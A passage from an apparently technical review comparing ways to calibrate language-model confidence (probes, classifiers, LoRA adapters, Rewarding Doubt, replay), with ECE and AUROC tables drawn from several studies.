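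Rescaling works best on a score that already ranks answers well. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities their RLVR model gave to its answer tokens. On HotpotQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but an ECE of 0.36. Rescaling could probably remove much of the calibration error on similar questions. It would help less on the six other datasets, where the AUROC was 0.60, or with the model trained on mathematics, whose AUROC on mathematics was only 0.52.

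### Probes and classifiers

A probe is a small network that takes the model's internal activations after a finished answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. A separate classifier is usually a second language model that estimates this probability from the text. Both learn from graded answers without changing the model that writes them.

Damani and colleagues added both to their RLVR models. Their two classifiers started as copies of Qwen2.5 7B and read the question along with the RLVR model's reasoning and answer. One trained with the log loss and the other with squared error. The probe was linear and used the final layer's activations. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC:

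| Source of confidence | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA: six other datasets | Trained on mathematics: three mathematics datasets | Trained on mathematics: five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, verbalized | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| RLVR, squared-error classifier | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
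| RLVR, linear probe | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.53 |
| RLCR, verbalized | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |

The classifiers and the probe don't change the RLVR model's answers, so they keep its accuracy. On mathematics, the classifiers also matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers much better than RLCR did. The probe did worse. On HotpotQA, its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55), despite a low ECE of 0.10.

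RLCR's advantage was clearest on other tasks after training on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics, the squared-error classifier came close to RLCR on other tasks. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, and RLVR's answers were 1.6 points more accurate than RLCR's. The classifier's main drawback in that case is that the developer has to train and run a second 7-billion-parameter model.

Some of RLCR's advantage comes from the analysis the model writes before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip this analysis, its ECE on other tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the log-loss classifier's 0.24. A classifier that reasoned about the answer before scoring it might therefore close much of the gap in ECE. Damani and colleagues also suggest that RLCR generalizes better because the model's accuracy keeps changing during training, so it has to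 keep revising its confidence.

Ma and colleagues also tested a classifier that needs less compute, a three-layer network that used only the token log-probabilities of a response. The RLVR model kept its accuracy, but its average ECE on mathematics was 0.271 with this classifier, compared with 0.128 for DCPO. They conclude that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations so much that a classifier added afterwards can't repair the model's calibration.

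The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The classifier had no access to the internal activations or the text. It also learned to predict the average success rate on each question, which doesn't teach it to tell a right response from a wrong one to the same question. Its AUROC was 0.575, while multiplying the response's token probabilities gave 0.749, so there was useful signal that the classifier failed to extract.

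### An adapter for the confidence alone

A LoRA adapter can replace the second model. The original model writes its answer with the adapter off, and the developer then switches the adapter on to get a confidence estimate. The adapter adds only a small set of weights, but the model has to process the question and answer again because the adapter changes its activations.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this design on six models: the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. They collected about 20,000 of the models' answers to questions from 16 datasets and graded them as right or wrong. With the adapter on, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence.

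A probe on the frozen model beat simple prompting on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, where the model had to write its own answer, good results required the adapter. Even an adapter trained on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended ones than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the methods without training, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Kapoor and colleagues also penalized the adapted model for moving away from the original model's predictions, which lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. The penalty can't have protected accuracy, because the adapter was off while the model answered. Staying close to the original model seems to have made the confidence estimates generalize better.

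The guarantee covers accuracy but not calibration on new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues tried three of the models on 62 easy programming problems, a subject missing from the training data:

| Model | Accuracy (%), with or without training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2 | 0.410 → 0.464 | 0.569 → 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 0.702 → 0.214 | 0.662 → 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0 | 0.527 → 0.561 | 0.471 → 0.702 |

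Discrimination improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. The temperature had been fitted on questions from the other datasets, so it didn't suit such hard problems. LLaMA-2 solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain.

A model trained this way can also score another model's answers. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. This is useful for commercial models available only through an API, as long as someone can collect and grade a small set of their answers.

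### Masking the loss and freezing the weights

Several methods train the confidence without training the answer directly. Jang and colleagues compute the loss only on the confidence tokens, and DCPO gives those tokens their own reward. Both use a mask to control which tokens produce the training signal, but the mask doesn't limit which weights that signal changes.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w to get a value h. It answers "A" if h is above 1 and "B" otherwise, and its confidence is v × h. With an input of 1, w = 1.2 and v = 0.75, it answers "A" with 90% confidence, but the confidence label is 30%.

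One step of gradient descent on the squared error of the confidence, at a learning rate of 0.25, changes w to 0.975 and v to 0.39. The confidence falls to 38%, but h is now below 1, so the answer changes to "B" even though the loss didn't include the answer.

If the developer freezes w and trains only v, the same step lowers the confidence to 47%. Further steps can bring it to 30%, and the answer remains "A". But the confidence can then use only the information in h. A probe has the same limitation, which may explain why Kapoor and colleagues' probe did worse on open-ended questions. An adapter avoids this limitation by providing one version of w for the answer and another for the confidence.

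### Rewarding only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model's verbalized confidence. The model writes an answer, which a program grades. The answer then becomes part of the prompt, and the model adds a confidence from 0 to 10. The model's reward is the log score of that confidence, with the confidence kept slightly away from 0% and 100%.

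When it covers a whole response, this reward encourages deliberate errors. *Rewarding Doubt* removes that incentive by rewarding only the confidence tokens. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say that this ensures the training doesn't affect correctness, but they update a LoRA adapter that the model also uses to answer. Accuracy is therefore something they observed, not something the design guarantees. These are the results on TriviaQA, the trained task:

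| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 → 63.1 | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 → 65.0 | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.9 → 41.9 | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4 → 52.8 | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 → 68.3 | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 |

Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points, so most of the changes could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 had the largest loss, at 1.6 points, and Gemma gained 1.4. The training took seven days on one GPU.

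Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared the trained Llama 3 8B with a probe. On TriviaQA, the probe had a slightly better ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). Neither method trained on the two datasets below:

| Test | ECE: original / probe / *Rewarding Doubt* | AUROC: original / probe / *Rewarding Doubt* |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 / 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.64 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.45 / 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.66 |

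The probe's ECE was much worse on new tasks than on the trained one, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments. *Rewarding Doubt* ranked answers better on both new datasets but improved ECE on only one.

The earlier models had only ordinary instruction tuning, whereas *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applied the method to Qwen3 8B as a second stage after RLVR. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.6% on mathematics, with almost three quarters of the gain coming from 90 AIME problems, and fell from 43.9% to 43.7% on other tasks. ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.169 on mathematics and from 0.515 to 0.240 on other tasks. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.145 and 0.312 in the same comparison, so the second stage was slightly worse calibrated on mathematics and better calibrated on other tasks.

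A second stage can lower accuracy if the reward also applies to the answer, as happened when Damani and colleagues' model fell to 0% on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues also describe a second stage, with 80 steps of calibration rewards after RLVR. This may be their off-policy run, though they don't say so. That run's average accuracy was 56.3%, which is 1.1 points below RLVR with a confidence prompt and 4.1 points below RLVR without one.

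Since *Rewarding Doubt* uses LoRA, a developer could guarantee that training doesn't change the answers by switching the adapter off for the answer and on for the confidence. Comparing accuracy on the same questions with the adapter on and off would also directly measure any loss from training, as long as the prompt is identical in both runs.

### Comparison with replay

The table compares these designs with confidence training that includes replay. The ECE ranges come from different models and datasets, so they are only roughly comparable.

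| Design | Same answers guaranteed? | Main cost | Calibration on new tasks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes, if applied only to the confidence | Held-out questions | Unreliable if the new questions are much harder or easier | Token probabilities, or a verbalized confidence to rescale |
| Probe | Yes | Graded answers and a small network | ECE of 0.21 to 0.48 | Internal activations |
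| Separate classifier | Yes | A second model to train and run | ECE of 0.24 to 0.33 | Text only |
| Adapter used only for confidence | Yes | A small adapter and a second pass over the answer | Good on new subjects and formats, mixed on programming | Model weights, or text if another model does the scoring |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | No, but average accuracy held | A reinforcement learning run | ECE of 0.11 to 0.29 | Text only |
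| Confidence training with replay | No | Extra training tokens | No direct test | Text only |

A company that runs its own model can use any of these designs and show the confidence beside the answer. People who use another company's model can't attach a probe or an adapter to it, but they can send its answers to a separate classifier. A model trained to write its own confidence is simpler for them, because they get the number with the answer and don't need a second system.

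Keeping the answers fixed also rules out improvements like those Jang and colleagues saw, though a system can use the score from a probe or classifier to decide when to try again or ask a person. If RLVR has already made a model worse at some kinds of reasoning, adding a probe or classifier won't reverse that loss, whereas replay during RLVR might have prevented it.

For a developer who only wants to avoid losing accuracy, an adapter used only for the confidence looks like the best starting point. It gives the same guarantee as a second model with far fewer resources, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it generalized better than a probe. Replay is more useful when one set of weights has to produce both the answer and the confidence. Combining the two can't further protect answers produced with the adapter off, but training the adapter on varied questions could improve its confidence estimates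 on new tasks.
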